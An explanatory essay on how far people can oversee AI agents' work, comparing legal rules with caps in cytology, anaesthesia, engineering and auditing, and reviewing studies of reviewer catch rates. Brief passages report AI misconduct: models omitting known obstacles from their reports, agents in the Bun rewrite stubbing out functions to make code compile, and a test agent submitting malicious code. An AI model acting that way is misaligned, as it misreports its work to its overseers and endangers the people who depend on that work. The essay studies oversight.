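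The California legislature's analysis of a new law gives a count of 1,641 decisions involving AI hallucinations, according to Benesch's *California's New AI Law* (2026). TechTarget's count is slightly higher. Neither count separates out cases where the person who signed had relied on someone else.

California's Senate Bill 574 takes effect on 1 January 2027. It forbids lawyers to delegate "the practice of law" to generative AI but defines neither "delegate" nor the quoted phrase, according to Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026). Lawyers must take reasonable steps to verify AI outputs. The duty is stricter for citations in California court filings. A responsible lawyer must personally verify every one, whether it came from an AI system, an associate or an old brief. The law also makes firms jointly responsible for their lawyers' sanctionable violations,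 according to Benesch, so a firm in Butler Snow's position might find it harder to escape sanctions in a California court.

Applying the citation rule to everyone somewhat weakens the efficiency objection, at least for citations, because lawyers would have to check them even without an agent. The federal appeals court for the western states took a similar view in *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), where lawyers had cited nonexistent cases and then denied using AI. According to WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026), the court said it was punishing them for breaking duties that apply however lawyers prepare their papers.

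Citations are also among the easiest things to check. A lawyer can see whether a case exists by spending a minute or two in a legal database, though deciding whether it supports the argument takes longer. Discovery responses contain few citations and consist mostly of statements about what the client has and objections to what the other side wants. In federal court, the lawyer who signs them certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry, which is a much vaguer duty than checking that a case exists. The clearest rules therefore cover the errors that are easiest to find, and a firm could follow them all and still send out the answer based on one mailbox.

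### Is an agent like a junior associate?

Lawyers often explain the duty to check AI's work by comparing the AI to a new colleague. The Alabama State Bar advises treating an AI draft like a first-year associate's first draft, which needs substantive review and not just proofreading. This is good advice about responsibility, because the partner is responsible for errors in a brief whether an associate or an agent drafted it. It is also a useful warning against reviewing only for style, since a draft can read well and misstate the law.

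But a partner who supervises an agent as she would an associate will expect some protections that she doesn't have. One is that an associate can lose her own licence. She must follow the professional rules even when a partner tells her not to, and the State Bar of California applies this to AI by requiring junior lawyers to judge for themselves whether it is proper to use a tool they have been told to use. An agent may be trained to refuse improper requests, but no bar can discipline it.

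An associate's skills also tend to be correlated. If she can explain a reinsurance treaty, the partner can safely assume that she can count the mailboxes on a list. The partner can't safely make this kind of assumption about an agent, as the consultants who used GPT-4 on a task it wasn't suited to discovered. Excellent contract summaries are a fair reason to let a new associate try discovery with some supervision, but a much weaker reason to let an agent try it.

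An agent's speed also changes how a lawyer supervises it. An associate might take two days over a set of discovery responses, which gives the partner time to ask how the search is going. An agent could draft responses for 20 cases overnight and leave them all for the morning. Stephens asks who the supervising lawyer is while a system runs through the night, and the rules are unclear on this. If the agent has misunderstood what counts as privileged, it may repeat the mistake in all 20 cases, whereas 20 associates would probably make different mistakes.

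Finally, a vendor can replace the model behind an agent without changing anything the partner sees on her screen, whereas an associate remains the same person from week to week. California's call for periodic reassessment is partly a response to such updates, but a firm can't time its tests well if it doesn't know when the model changes. It would do well to require advance notice of model changes in its vendor contract, which is one place where Oregon's focus on the vendor is useful.

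## How do other professions limit what one person may supervise?

An American laboratory worker who screens Pap smears may examine at most 100 slides a day, and Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, pays an anaesthetist for directing at most four cases at once. No rule limits how many drafts a lawyer may review in a day. Engineers and auditors have no numerical limit either, but an engineer may not put her seal on plans unless she directed the work, and an auditor must supervise more closely when the risk is higher or the assistant is less able.

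### A hundred slides a day

A cytotechnologist examines a Pap smear, a sample of cells from the cervix, for signs of cancer or its precursors. One slide can hold tens of thousands of cells, and perhaps only a few of them are abnormal. If the cytotechnologist misses those few and reports the slide as negative, nothing alerts the patient or her doctor to the mistake.

In the 1980s, some laboratories became notorious for missing abnormalities in Pap smears. The Los Angeles Times' *Pap Smears* reports that Loretta Embree was told for four years that her tests were normal. Three laboratories had handled them before a fourth found the abnormality. Medical experts put the error rate as high as 20%. The Los Angeles Times' *Tarzana Lab to Lose Medi-Cal, Medicare for Cancer Tests* describes "Pap mills" where technologists read four times as many specimens as experts recommended, and companies that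 paid technologists by the specimen. According to Reason's *A Woman's Worry* (1993), Congress passed a law regulating laboratories in 1988 after several women died of cervical cancer following false negatives from high-volume laboratories. Three professional societies opposed the law.

CMS (2025), the federal agency that runs Medicare and oversees laboratories, sets out the resulting regulation, 42 CFR 493.1274, in its manual for inspectors. Nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours across all the laboratories where they work. Examining 100 must take at least eight hours, or an average of at least 4.8 minutes per slide. Someone who spends four hours a day at the microscope may examine at most 50. The 100-slide limit is an absolute maximum, and laboratories may not use it as a performance target. A supervisor must use each screener's measured performance to set an individual limit,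 rather than one limit for the whole laboratory. The supervisor must reassess each limit at least every six months.

The laboratory must also check accuracy, which the cap does not measure. Before results go out, a second qualified person re-examines at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists call negative. The laboratory picks these cases at random, includes some from higher-risk patients, and keeps the cytotechnologists from knowing which ones it will pick. A cytotechnologist who rescreens slides counts them towards her own limit. A senior supervisor confirms every suspected abnormality. When a patient is found to have cancer or a serious precursor, the laboratory re-examines any negative slides it still has from her past five years.

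Regulators have already adapted the cap to AI. FDA's *Evaluation of Automatic Class III Designation for Genius Digital Diagnostics System* covers software that picks out suspicious cells from a scanned slide and shows them to a cytologist. Each case she reviews this way counts as half a slide, so she may review up to 200 a day. If she also examines the whole glass slide, the case counts as one and a half. CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports that regulators agreed on the same weights for machine-assisted review. The lower weight for Genius is based on a clinical study of that device, and the manufacturer must keep the algorithm at a fixed version. A law firm has no comparable basis for lighter review if its vendor replaces the model behind its agent.

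The study also gives some reason to doubt that time per slide matters most. One of its 12 cytologists spent a median of 46 seconds per case and caught 92% of abnormal cases, while another spent a median of 116 seconds and caught 81%. Across the group, FDA found almost no relation between speed and detection. But the sample is small, and comparing a fast reader with a slow one doesn't show how the same reader performs when hurried.

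States can be stricter. New York caps most screeners at 80 gynaecological slides a day, though the New York State Department of Health's *Specialty Requirements by Category* (2026) proposes raising this to 100. The state also requires laboratories to reassess screeners every three months, instead of every six, during their first year with a semi-automated device. A firm could sensibly reassess associates more often during their first year of reviewing an agent's work.

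### Four patients at a time

An anaesthetist can leave a nurse anaesthetist with one patient and go to see another. Medicare calls this "medical direction" and pays for up to four concurrent cases under 42 CFR 415.110 (reproduced by FindLaw), provided the physician meets seven conditions for each patient. According to Becker's ASC's *7 Rules for Medical Direction of Nurse Anesthetists*, she must examine the patient beforehand, prescribe the anaesthesia plan, personally take part in its most demanding stages, ensure that qualified people carry out the procedures, and check on the patient frequently. She must also stay physically available for emergencies and provide any care the patient needs afterwards.

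The ratio follows partly from these conditions, because a physician can't wake two patients in different rooms at the same moment. So the rule covers the physician's presence as well as the number of patients, and it specifies when presence matters most, typically when the patient goes under anesthesia (induction) and when the patient wakes (emergence).

This is a condition of payment, so it doesn't forbid a physician from overseeing a fifth case. But it does restrain a financial temptation, because CMS pays half the usual fee for each directed case, so directing four similar cases earns twice as much as handling one personally. The limit is also lower for some less experienced subordinates. Coronis Health, a billing company, reads Medicare's manual as generally barring an anaesthetist who is teaching resident doctors from taking a third concurrent case.

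A partner could use this approach for discovery by approving the list of mailboxes before the agent starts, checking on the search, and deciding the difficult privilege questions herself. That would probably prevent the missing mailbox. But anaesthetists know from long experience which stages are dangerous, and the partner has no such experience with untested work.

Rules about physical presence can also become awkward when technology changes. Cytologists must evaluate slides on the premises of a certified laboratory, and CMS now applies this rule to digital images too. The pathologists' society ASCP (2026) wants the agency to let pathologists review the images remotely again. The reviewer's location matters little for an agent's work, but she needs access to the trace and the files, and the power to stop the run.

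### Plans the engineer didn't direct

An engineer who seals a set of plans is telling the client and the public that a licensed person answers for them. The licensing rules therefore require her to have been in "responsible charge" of the work. The Alabama Administrative Code requires her to have made the decisions on technical matters of policy and design. The Nebraska Board of Engineers and Architects, in the *Nebraska Administrative Code*, requires her to have the authority to change or reject work in progress, to use it through continuous examination and direction, and to know the project's scope and limitations personally.

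Under engineering rules, adequate supervision depends on how well the engineer knows and controls the work. The rules don't cap the number of projects, but a busy engineer can still take on too many. The National Society of Professional Engineers describes a chief engineer who sealed plans prepared by his staff. He had too many projects to review every design in detail, so he relied on his confidence in the people he had hired. The society's ethics board held that, despite this confidence, he should have been involved in establishing the design concept.

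NSPE's *Responsible Charge* describes an engineer who takes an active part from conception to completion. Reviewing finished drawings without having taken part in the design isn't enough. This standard is much stricter than the one most reviewers of AI agents face. An associate who receives a finished discovery draft in the morning, without having planned or watched the search, would not meet it.

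NCBELS's *Responsible Charge Rule Amendment Article* (2024) reports that North Carolina has removed the word "employee" from its version of the responsible charge rule. The state still bans engineers from sealing work they didn't personally supervise, so the test is how much control the engineer had, regardless of who did the drafting. This test is fairly easy to extend to an agent's work. Some rules elsewhere make exceptions. One in Utah, which Counsel Stack reproduces, lets an engineer seal certain plans by unlicensed people if she first reviews them thoroughly and corrects them. Lawyers do something similar with an agent's draft.

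Samsami, in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects*, notes that the engineering profession's model law requires an engineer in responsible charge to be able to answer questions about the decisions made. A law partner could apply the same test before signing a discovery response, and hold off if she can't explain which mailboxes the agent searched and why it left the others out.

### More review for a weaker assistant

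Audits of public companies involve large teams, and junior staff do much of the detailed work. The American audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), doesn't limit the size of the team or the hours of work one partner may oversee. Its standard *AS 1201* instead makes the extent of supervision depend on the company, the assigned work, the risk of a material misstatement in the accounts, and each team member's knowledge, skill and ability.

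Some duties stay with the partner even if senior colleagues help her supervise. Before the audit report goes out, she must review enough of the documentation to determine that the team carried out the audit as planned, that its significant judgements were appropriate, and that the evidence supports its conclusions. Another audit firm that does part of the work must affirm in writing that it followed its instructions or explain where it did not.

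Of the four professions' rules, this one comes closest to addressing demonstrated reliability. A partner who followed it would review discovery more closely than contract summaries, because the agent has a record only on the summaries. But the standard leaves her to judge an assistant's ability, which for a person she can do from qualifications, past audits and conversation. It also relies on team members to report significant problems, so it works less well with an agent that leaves a known obstacle out of its report, as OpenAI found its GPT-6.2 models were more likely to do.

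### Applying the cytology rule to 1,000 documents a day

Suppose an agent writes 1,000 documents a day and makes a serious error in 20 of them. Reviewers catch 60% of the errors in what they read and raise no false alarms. Under a cytology-style rule, people examine every document, at most 100 each, so the organisation needs ten reviewers. They catch 12 of the errors and pass 988 documents. Others then recheck 10% of those, or about 99. That makes

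1,000 + 99 = 1,099 readings,

which takes 11 reviewers working at their limit all day. The second reading catches only about half an error a day on average, so seven or eight bad documents still go out.

A manager might prefer to treat the agent as the cytotechnologist and have a person recheck only 10% of its output. One reviewer could then read all 100 documents selected each day, but they would contain only two of the 20 errors on average, and she would catch 1.2. Nearly 19 bad documents would go out every day. After 20 working days, she would have found about 24 errors, enough to show that the agent has a problem, but about 376 would have gone out. Rechecking a tenth of the work is a good way to measure a screener's accuracy, but it corrects few errors. In cytology, the screener is a trained person who has already examined every slide and whose own workload is limited.

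The estimate of 11 reviewers also depends on a document taking no longer to check than a slide. If each document took half an hour, the figure used earlier for contracts, a reviewer could check 16 a day and the organisation would need 69 reviewers.

### Would a cap work for AI agents?

Samsami, a civil engineer, argues that organisations should state their capacity to review AI output as a ratio to the volume produced, and make that ratio auditable. If a company records only "human review", an auditor has nothing to test.

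Limiting the number of agents per supervisor, as Medicare limits the number of patients, would work poorly. Four nurse anaesthetists look after four patients at human speed, and each has known training. Four agents might produce 40 documents a day or 40,000, and their training gives the supervisor no comparable assurance about a new task. A cap on AI work therefore has to count outputs or decisions. Even then, legal documents vary far more than Pap slides, so a limit of 100 documents that is too strict for appointment letters would be too lax for merger agreements.

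Cytologists have criticised fixed caps too. Gill (2012), in *Automated Cytology Workload*, thought almost any lower limit would be an improvement but wrote that "adjusting numbers alone is insufficient". The cytotechnologists' society ASCT (2012) pointed out that the 100-slide rule predated automated screening and asked for more flexibility. An earlier federal limit of 80 slides also raised demand for cytotechnologists, who were already scarce, and their salaries rose sharply, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Biomed Firms Race to Improve Pap Smear Tests*.

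*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) raises the same efficiency objection to effective oversight of agents in general. According to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026), Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, thinks it is unlikely to be practical for humans to oversee every action an agent takes. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) adds that the speed and volume of agents' work already strain accountability when one person oversees one agent, and that the problem becomes acute when a few people are responsible for many agents.

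These are good objections to requiring a person to read everything forever and to using one number for every kind of work. They are weaker against a limit that an organisation sets for each reviewer and document type based on measured performance, and relaxes as the agent builds a track record. The cytology rule already has individual limits and a lower weight for one tested AI system. If needing 11 reviewers makes an untested agent uneconomic, the organisation can start it on 100 documents a day.

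Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) propose something similar in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government. An organisation would set a maximum review load for each reviewer, depending on the level of risk and the period, and would test reviewers by planting known errors among the real outputs. If the work exceeded the maximum, the organisation would add reviewers, or slow or pause the agents. Slowing or pausing the agents is essential because they can keep producing documents after a reviewer has reached her limit.

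## How many of an agent's errors do reviewers catch?

Several earlier calculations are based on a reviewer catching 60% of the errors in what she reads. Recent experiments suggest that this is too high. In the three 2026 studies closest to the associate's job, people caught between 14% and 54% of the errors put in front of them.

### Programmers and silent errors

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 programmers six short Python tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. The agent's code was correct on two tasks, had an error that made the automatic checks fail on another two, and had a silent error that passed the checks on the other two. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functionality. Before handing the code over, participants could read it, edit it, run it on their own examples or ask the agent about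 it.

Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent errors, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed (79%), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the error, so asking reviewers whether they are sure may reveal very little. The time they spent was more informative, averaging 10.8 minutes when they resolved the error and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, though some of the extra time presumably went on the repair itself.

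In 65 of the 71 cases, the programmer did more than run the required checks. In 23 cases the extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its own code. In 40 cases it was aimed at a particular requirement of the task, and 35 of those checks produced evidence that could have exposed the error. In five of those 35 cases the programmer didn't see what the evidence meant, and in four she recognised the error but failed to fix it. Programmers fixed the error in the remaining 26 cases, and in two others by different means.

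One of the tasks shows the difference between the two kinds of checking. The agent's code was supposed to keep a running total of a member's charges, but it ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. Rereading a discovery draft for consistency is also a generic check. To find the unsearched mailbox, an associate would have to compare the agent's search log with a list of the people whose email the request covers.

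The 39% is an average over errors that the researchers chose. Participants resolved 75% of the errors in the billing task but only 8% in the hardest task.

More skilled programmers resolved more of the silent errors. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, which is some evidence that the contracts lawyer's familiarity with the agent is not a good reason to give her the discovery drafts.

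A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent errors that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Across all tasks, participants did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure.

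The participants improved from 28% to 51% in the second half of the session, after the researchers showed them how their first three solutions had done. They checked about as often as before but chose better checks. It's hard to know how much of this would carry over to an office, because one participant said the results had made him suspect a trap in the questions, and few reviewers at work get a prompt, accurate list of what they missed.

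The participants were also young programmers, mostly of intermediate skill, doing small exercises in a laboratory while wearing smart glasses. Senior engineers might catch more errors, but errors can occur in many more places in a real job.

### Reading the trace

If checking outputs is so unreliable, showing people what the agent did might help. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar et al., 2026) tested this in three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. The agent, Magentic-UI, works in a web browser and shows its steps, reasons and screenshots in a trace.

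In the first study, participants used the ordinary trace. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended in a wrong answer. In six of them the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them reached the right answer. People found the trace long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final result.

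The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. Participants identified 39% of the wrong answers when given a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when given a list of what the task required and what the agent had assumed. The tasks differed between formats, so some of this gap may be because the questions paired with the list were easier.

For the third study, the researchers built a new interface around the list of requirements and assumptions, with links from each item to the evidence in the trace. Each participant judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with the new interface. Half of the eight answers were wrong. Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly (73%) with the ordinary trace and 37 of 48 (77%) with the new interface.

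This small gain came from rejecting fewer correct answers, not from catching more errors. According to counts derived from the published averages, participants identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface but rejected two fewer correct answers with the new one.

When participants caught an error, they did so faster with the new interface, in about 230 seconds instead of 271. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was also higher with the new interface, at 4.8 instead of 3.6 on a seven-point scale. With only 12 participants, all of these estimates are imprecise, and the data are compatible with either a real improvement in accuracy or some loss. The researchers suspect that green ticks added to the false confidence, because the interface showed a tick beside a requirement even when the agent wrongly believed it had met it. They also point out that many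 participants redid the task in the browser, which would have narrowed any difference between the interfaces.

### One dangerous command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports the largest experiment and the lowest catch rate. In a test environment, 1,053 paid testers worked with Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, researchers replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. A classifier, a separate AI system that blocks risky actions, stopped 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers caught six that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

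Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this comparison is between different people. The drop may well be due to fatigue or habit, but the testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been quicker to click from the start.

The 13.6% may not hold in an office, because the testers had no code of their own at risk. They knew they were in a study but not what it was measuring, and they could reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment would do damage. An engineer reviewing a command to delete her employer's database would probably be more careful, although Anthropic also found that real users approve nearly all prompts.

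The company also has a commercial interest in the result, since the post promotes the classifier as the new default. The post gives no false-alarm rate for either side of this experiment, which matters because a classifier that blocked every command would have scored 100%.

### How many errors are left

Let *e* be the share of outputs with an error before review, and *c* the reviewer's catch rate. If she reads everything and correctly fixes whatever she catches, the share that still has an error afterwards is

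*e*(1 − *c*).

Suppose the agent gets 10% of 200 discovery answers wrong, and the associate catches errors at the rate the programmers resolved them. Then

0.10 × (1 − 0.39) = 0.061,

and about 12 of the 20 wrong answers go to the other side. To get the final error rate down to 1%, she would have to catch 90% of the errors, which is well above the average rate in any of the three studies. Alternatively, the firm could keep the same associate and find an agent that makes errors in only 1.6% of its answers.

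Nobody knows *e*, the agent's error rate, on untested work. If the agent gets 30% of the answers wrong instead of 10%, 18% of all answers will still be wrong after the same associate reviews them. Measuring how well she catches errors therefore doesn't replace testing the agent.

With a second reviewer, the share that survives falls to *e*(1 − *c*)², or 3.7% in the example, if the two reviewers miss errors independently. Their misses are unlikely to be independent, because an error that is hard for one person to see is usually hard for the next.

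Suppose half of all errors are like those in the programmers' hardest task, with a catch rate of 8%, and half are like those in the billing task, at 75%. One reviewer then misses 58.5% of them. If a second reviewer's misses were independent of the first's, both would miss 34% of the errors. In this example they both miss 45%, because most of the errors the first reviewer misses are the hard kind. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) gives another reason to expect shared mistakes. People who all see very few positive cases tend to develop the same bias against reporting one.

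### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer could catch every error by rejecting everything, so a catch rate means little without a false-alarm rate. In signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study such judgments, both rates are determined by the reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well she can tell a wrong output from a right one, and her threshold, which is how much evidence she needs before she objects. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who oversee AI.

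The usual measure of sensitivity is

*d′* = *z*(catch rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. Someone who is guessing rejects right and wrong outputs equally often and has a *d′* of 0.

In two studies, reviewers caught fewer than half of the errors and also rejected some correct work. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026), 86 programmers judged short AI-written statements of what a piece of code should do. They rejected 49% of the wrong statements and 26% of the correct ones. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos and rejected 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments.

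The programmers caught slightly more errors, but the experts were much better at telling errors from correct work (their *d′* is about 1.1, and the programmers' is about 0.6). The experts caught fewer because they were less willing to object. With a 26% false-alarm rate, the experts would have caught about 69% of the errors, assuming bell curves of equal width.

An employer can sometimes move a reviewer's threshold by telling her which mistakes matter more, but improving her sensitivity takes more skill, more time or better evidence. According to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), monitoring depends on whether a person can access the relevant cues, whether she notices them, and how she interprets them. The associate who sees only the finished draft has no cue about the missing mailbox, so her sensitivity to that error is zero however carefully she reads.

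Even when reviewers notice an error, they may not act on it. The *EduPanel* experts also gave their own ratings, and they often recognised a bad assessment without changing their rating.

### Why rare errors are harder to catch

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes a classic experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. They missed 7% of the targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

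*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons of this kind from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's thresholds rose by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their sensitivity did not reliably change. The professionals in these studies, radiologists and airport security officers, showed no reliable advantage over novices. Smaller studies tended to find bigger effects, so the average is probably somewhat too high.

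A higher threshold can be a sensible response to rare errors. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong. A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes as possible, counting misses and false alarms equally, should object only when the evidence is at least

(1 − *p*)/*p*

times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one. When half the outputs are wrong, this ratio is 1. When 2% are wrong, it is 49. Take a reviewer with a *d′* of 2, which is better than either group above. She would catch 84% of the errors in the first case and only 17% in the second, with exactly the same skill.

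People usually shift less than they should by this calculation. The calculation is also wrong for a law firm, because sending out a privileged letter is far worse than looking twice at a harmless one. If a miss is 49 times as bad as a false alarm, the two factors cancel and the reviewer should go back to catching 84%.

Getting people to lower their threshold is hard. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including making searchers slow down and having two people search together. The only one that helped was adding short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they had been right, but it also produced more false alarms. This lends some support to planting known errors among an agent's real outputs, which makes errors more common for the reviewer.

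Caruso and colleagues found that telling people the result after every item was associated with a larger shift, probably because nearly every message confirms that there was nothing to find. Office reviewers rarely get such feedback, so laboratory studies that provide it may exaggerate the problem. Most of this research also used letters, luggage scans and medical images. The experiments don't test what happens when a lawyer reads her hundredth correct summary, though it is reasonable to expect something similar.

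If the effect carries over, the catch rate in *e*(1 − *c*) depends on the error rate, and reviewers will catch a smaller share of a better agent's errors. Suppose the vendor improves the agent so that its error rate falls from 10% to 1% of answers, and the associate's catch rate drops from 60% to 30% as a result. The share of wrong answers after review falls from 4% to 0.7%. The firm is still much better off, but with a constant catch rate the share would have fallen to 0.4%.

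Experiments may also overstate how many errors reviewers catch, because errors are more common in them than in ordinary work. Half of the answers in the third trace study were wrong, and a third of the programmers' tasks contained a silent error. Anthropic's testers faced only one dangerous command per session, which is closer to ordinary work in this respect, and they had by far the lowest catch rate. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute that to rarity alone.

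### What people take as proof

A reviewer sees an agent's answer before she has her own, which makes errors harder to notice. Mitchell and colleagues describe anchoring bias, in which people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own. Automation bias can affect experts too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 2020 research in which dermatologists became less accurate after seeing an AI's wrong answer. The associate could partly protect herself by writing down which mailboxes the request covers before opening the draft.

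People also rely on signs of quality that have little to do with whether the answer is right. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as evidence of accuracy. Experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan said, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. Such signs are a better guide to a junior lawyer's work, because a lawyer who writes well also tends to be accurate.

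In the trace studies, participants who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent's process had seemed reasonable. It often was, but a reasonable plan doesn't show that the agent carried out every step. Of the three summaries, the flowchart emphasized the process most and had the lowest catch rate.

Explanations don't reliably help reviewers catch errors. Kaufman and Murali attached a plain-English comment, meant as an explanation, to most of the statements their programmers judged. Overall, the comments did not improve accuracy. Poor comments could reduce it, and they raised average confidence from 3.99 out of 5 with no comment to 4.25.

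Reviewers miss many errors in human work as well. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) describes trials of peer review, in which scientists check a paper before a journal publishes it. In one trial, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 out of nine, and short training courses helped only a little. A firm therefore shouldn't blame the agent for every error its associate misses, or assume that its reviews caught most errors before it started using the agent.

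### When a reviewer improves the result

Human review sometimes stops serious harm. In July 2026, the maintainer of an open-source project refused malicious code from an agent that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). A student had warned him about it, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026).

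*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, roughly as a reviewer does. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations.

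The results behind the average depended on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone.

One team of researchers used the same experimental design for two tasks and found that people working with an AI were more accurate than the AI alone at one and less accurate at the other. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 81%, and people with the AI 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 55%, and people with the AI 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

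Compared with using the AI alone, the people who looked at birds cut the error rate from 27% to 10%. The people who looked at hotel reviews raised it from 27% to 31%. The formula *e*(1 − *c*) can't produce an increase, because it assumes that a reviewer never turns a right answer into a wrong one. If she spoils a share *s* of the correct outputs, the final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*s*,

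and her review helps only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*. With the contract agent's 2% error rate and a catch rate of 60%, she must spoil fewer than about 1.2% of the correct summaries. An employment lawyer who "corrects" summaries of reinsurance treaties could easily exceed that. A false alarm does no such damage if it only makes her look again and leave the summary alone, though it still costs time.

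Most of these experiments predate agents, and most involved choosing from a fixed set of options. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 1,955 results from 420 papers, and found much the same pattern. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than the better of the person or the AI alone by 0.35. Only 171 of the results included the AI working alone, and AI agents did nearly all of the searching, reading and data extraction for the paper, with small checks by the researchers. Results in both analyses varied a great deal, so neither average predicts what would happen at a particular firm.

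The newer analysis also found better results where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This is only a correlation, but real work with agents provides some support for it. *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three experiments in which a person working with a lead agent and several sub-agents detected 12%, 12% and 26% of the sub-agents' errors. Those rates are low, but the agents also caught errors, which left fewer for the person to find. The person often spotted problems that needed scientific judgement, particularly by looking at plots, while the agents often found errors in code and logs.

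In discovery, a simple program could compare the list of mailboxes with the search log. This would give the associate more time for the privilege decisions and objections, where a litigator's judgement is most likely to be better than the agent's.

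## How much agent output can one person review?

Suppose the associate has six hours a day for review, and checking a set of discovery responses takes her three hours if she doesn't repeat the agent's search of the files. Her review capacity, the amount she can check properly, is then

6 hours ÷ 3 hours per draft = 2 drafts a day.

If the agent drafts responses for 20 cases every night, the queue grows by 18 drafts a day. After two working weeks, 180 drafts are waiting, which is 90 days of work for her. Discovery has deadlines, so the firm probably won't let the backlog build up. Instead, she will spend 18 minutes on each draft to get through all 20 in her six hours. The firm will still record that a lawyer reviewed every draft.

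Corrections also reduce how much one person can review. Developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues that whenever they asked an agent to fix something, they had to review all the code again, because the agent might have changed other parts. If the associate sends each draft back once and then rereads it in full, she finishes one case a day instead of two.

Queues also form before a reviewer reaches her limit, because work arrives unevenly and some of it takes longer than usual. In the simplest model from queueing theory, where arrivals and review times both vary at random, the average time from a draft's arrival to the end of its review is

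*m* / (1 − *u*),

where *m* is the average review time and *u* is the share of her capacity in use. With half her capacity in use, a three-hour review takes six working hours, including the wait. At 90% it takes 30. A manager who tries to keep a reviewer fully busy will therefore cause long delays, and may then press her to go faster.

### A million lines in 11 days

In May 2026 the engineer Jarred Sumner used AI agents to translate Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes up to 64 copies of Claude working at once for 11 days, with one engineer supervising.

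The Zig version, which was the input, had 535,496 lines, not counting comments. At 400 lines an hour, an assumed pace for careful reading, one person would need about 1,340 hours to read that much. The change that Sumner merged added 1,009,272 lines, which would take about 2,520 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. The exact pace hardly matters, because to read the whole change within the 11 days, Sumner would have had to read about one line a second without sleeping.

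Sumner read only part of the Rust code, comparing it side by side with the Zig, and relied mainly on tests. Bun already had a large test suite written in a third language, so the same tests could run on the old and new versions. On one operating system, the tests made nearly 1.4 million individual checks. Sumner merged the new version only after every test had passed on all platforms, and confirmed by hand that the tests were really running. Two other copies of Claude had reviewed each change.

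Much of the human attention went to how the agents worked. Sumner tested the process on three files before running it on all 1,448. Later, when told to make the code compile, the agents began replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins and writing long comments to justify workarounds. Sumner told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the behaviour stopped within hours, far less time than it would have taken to find each stand-in by reading the code.

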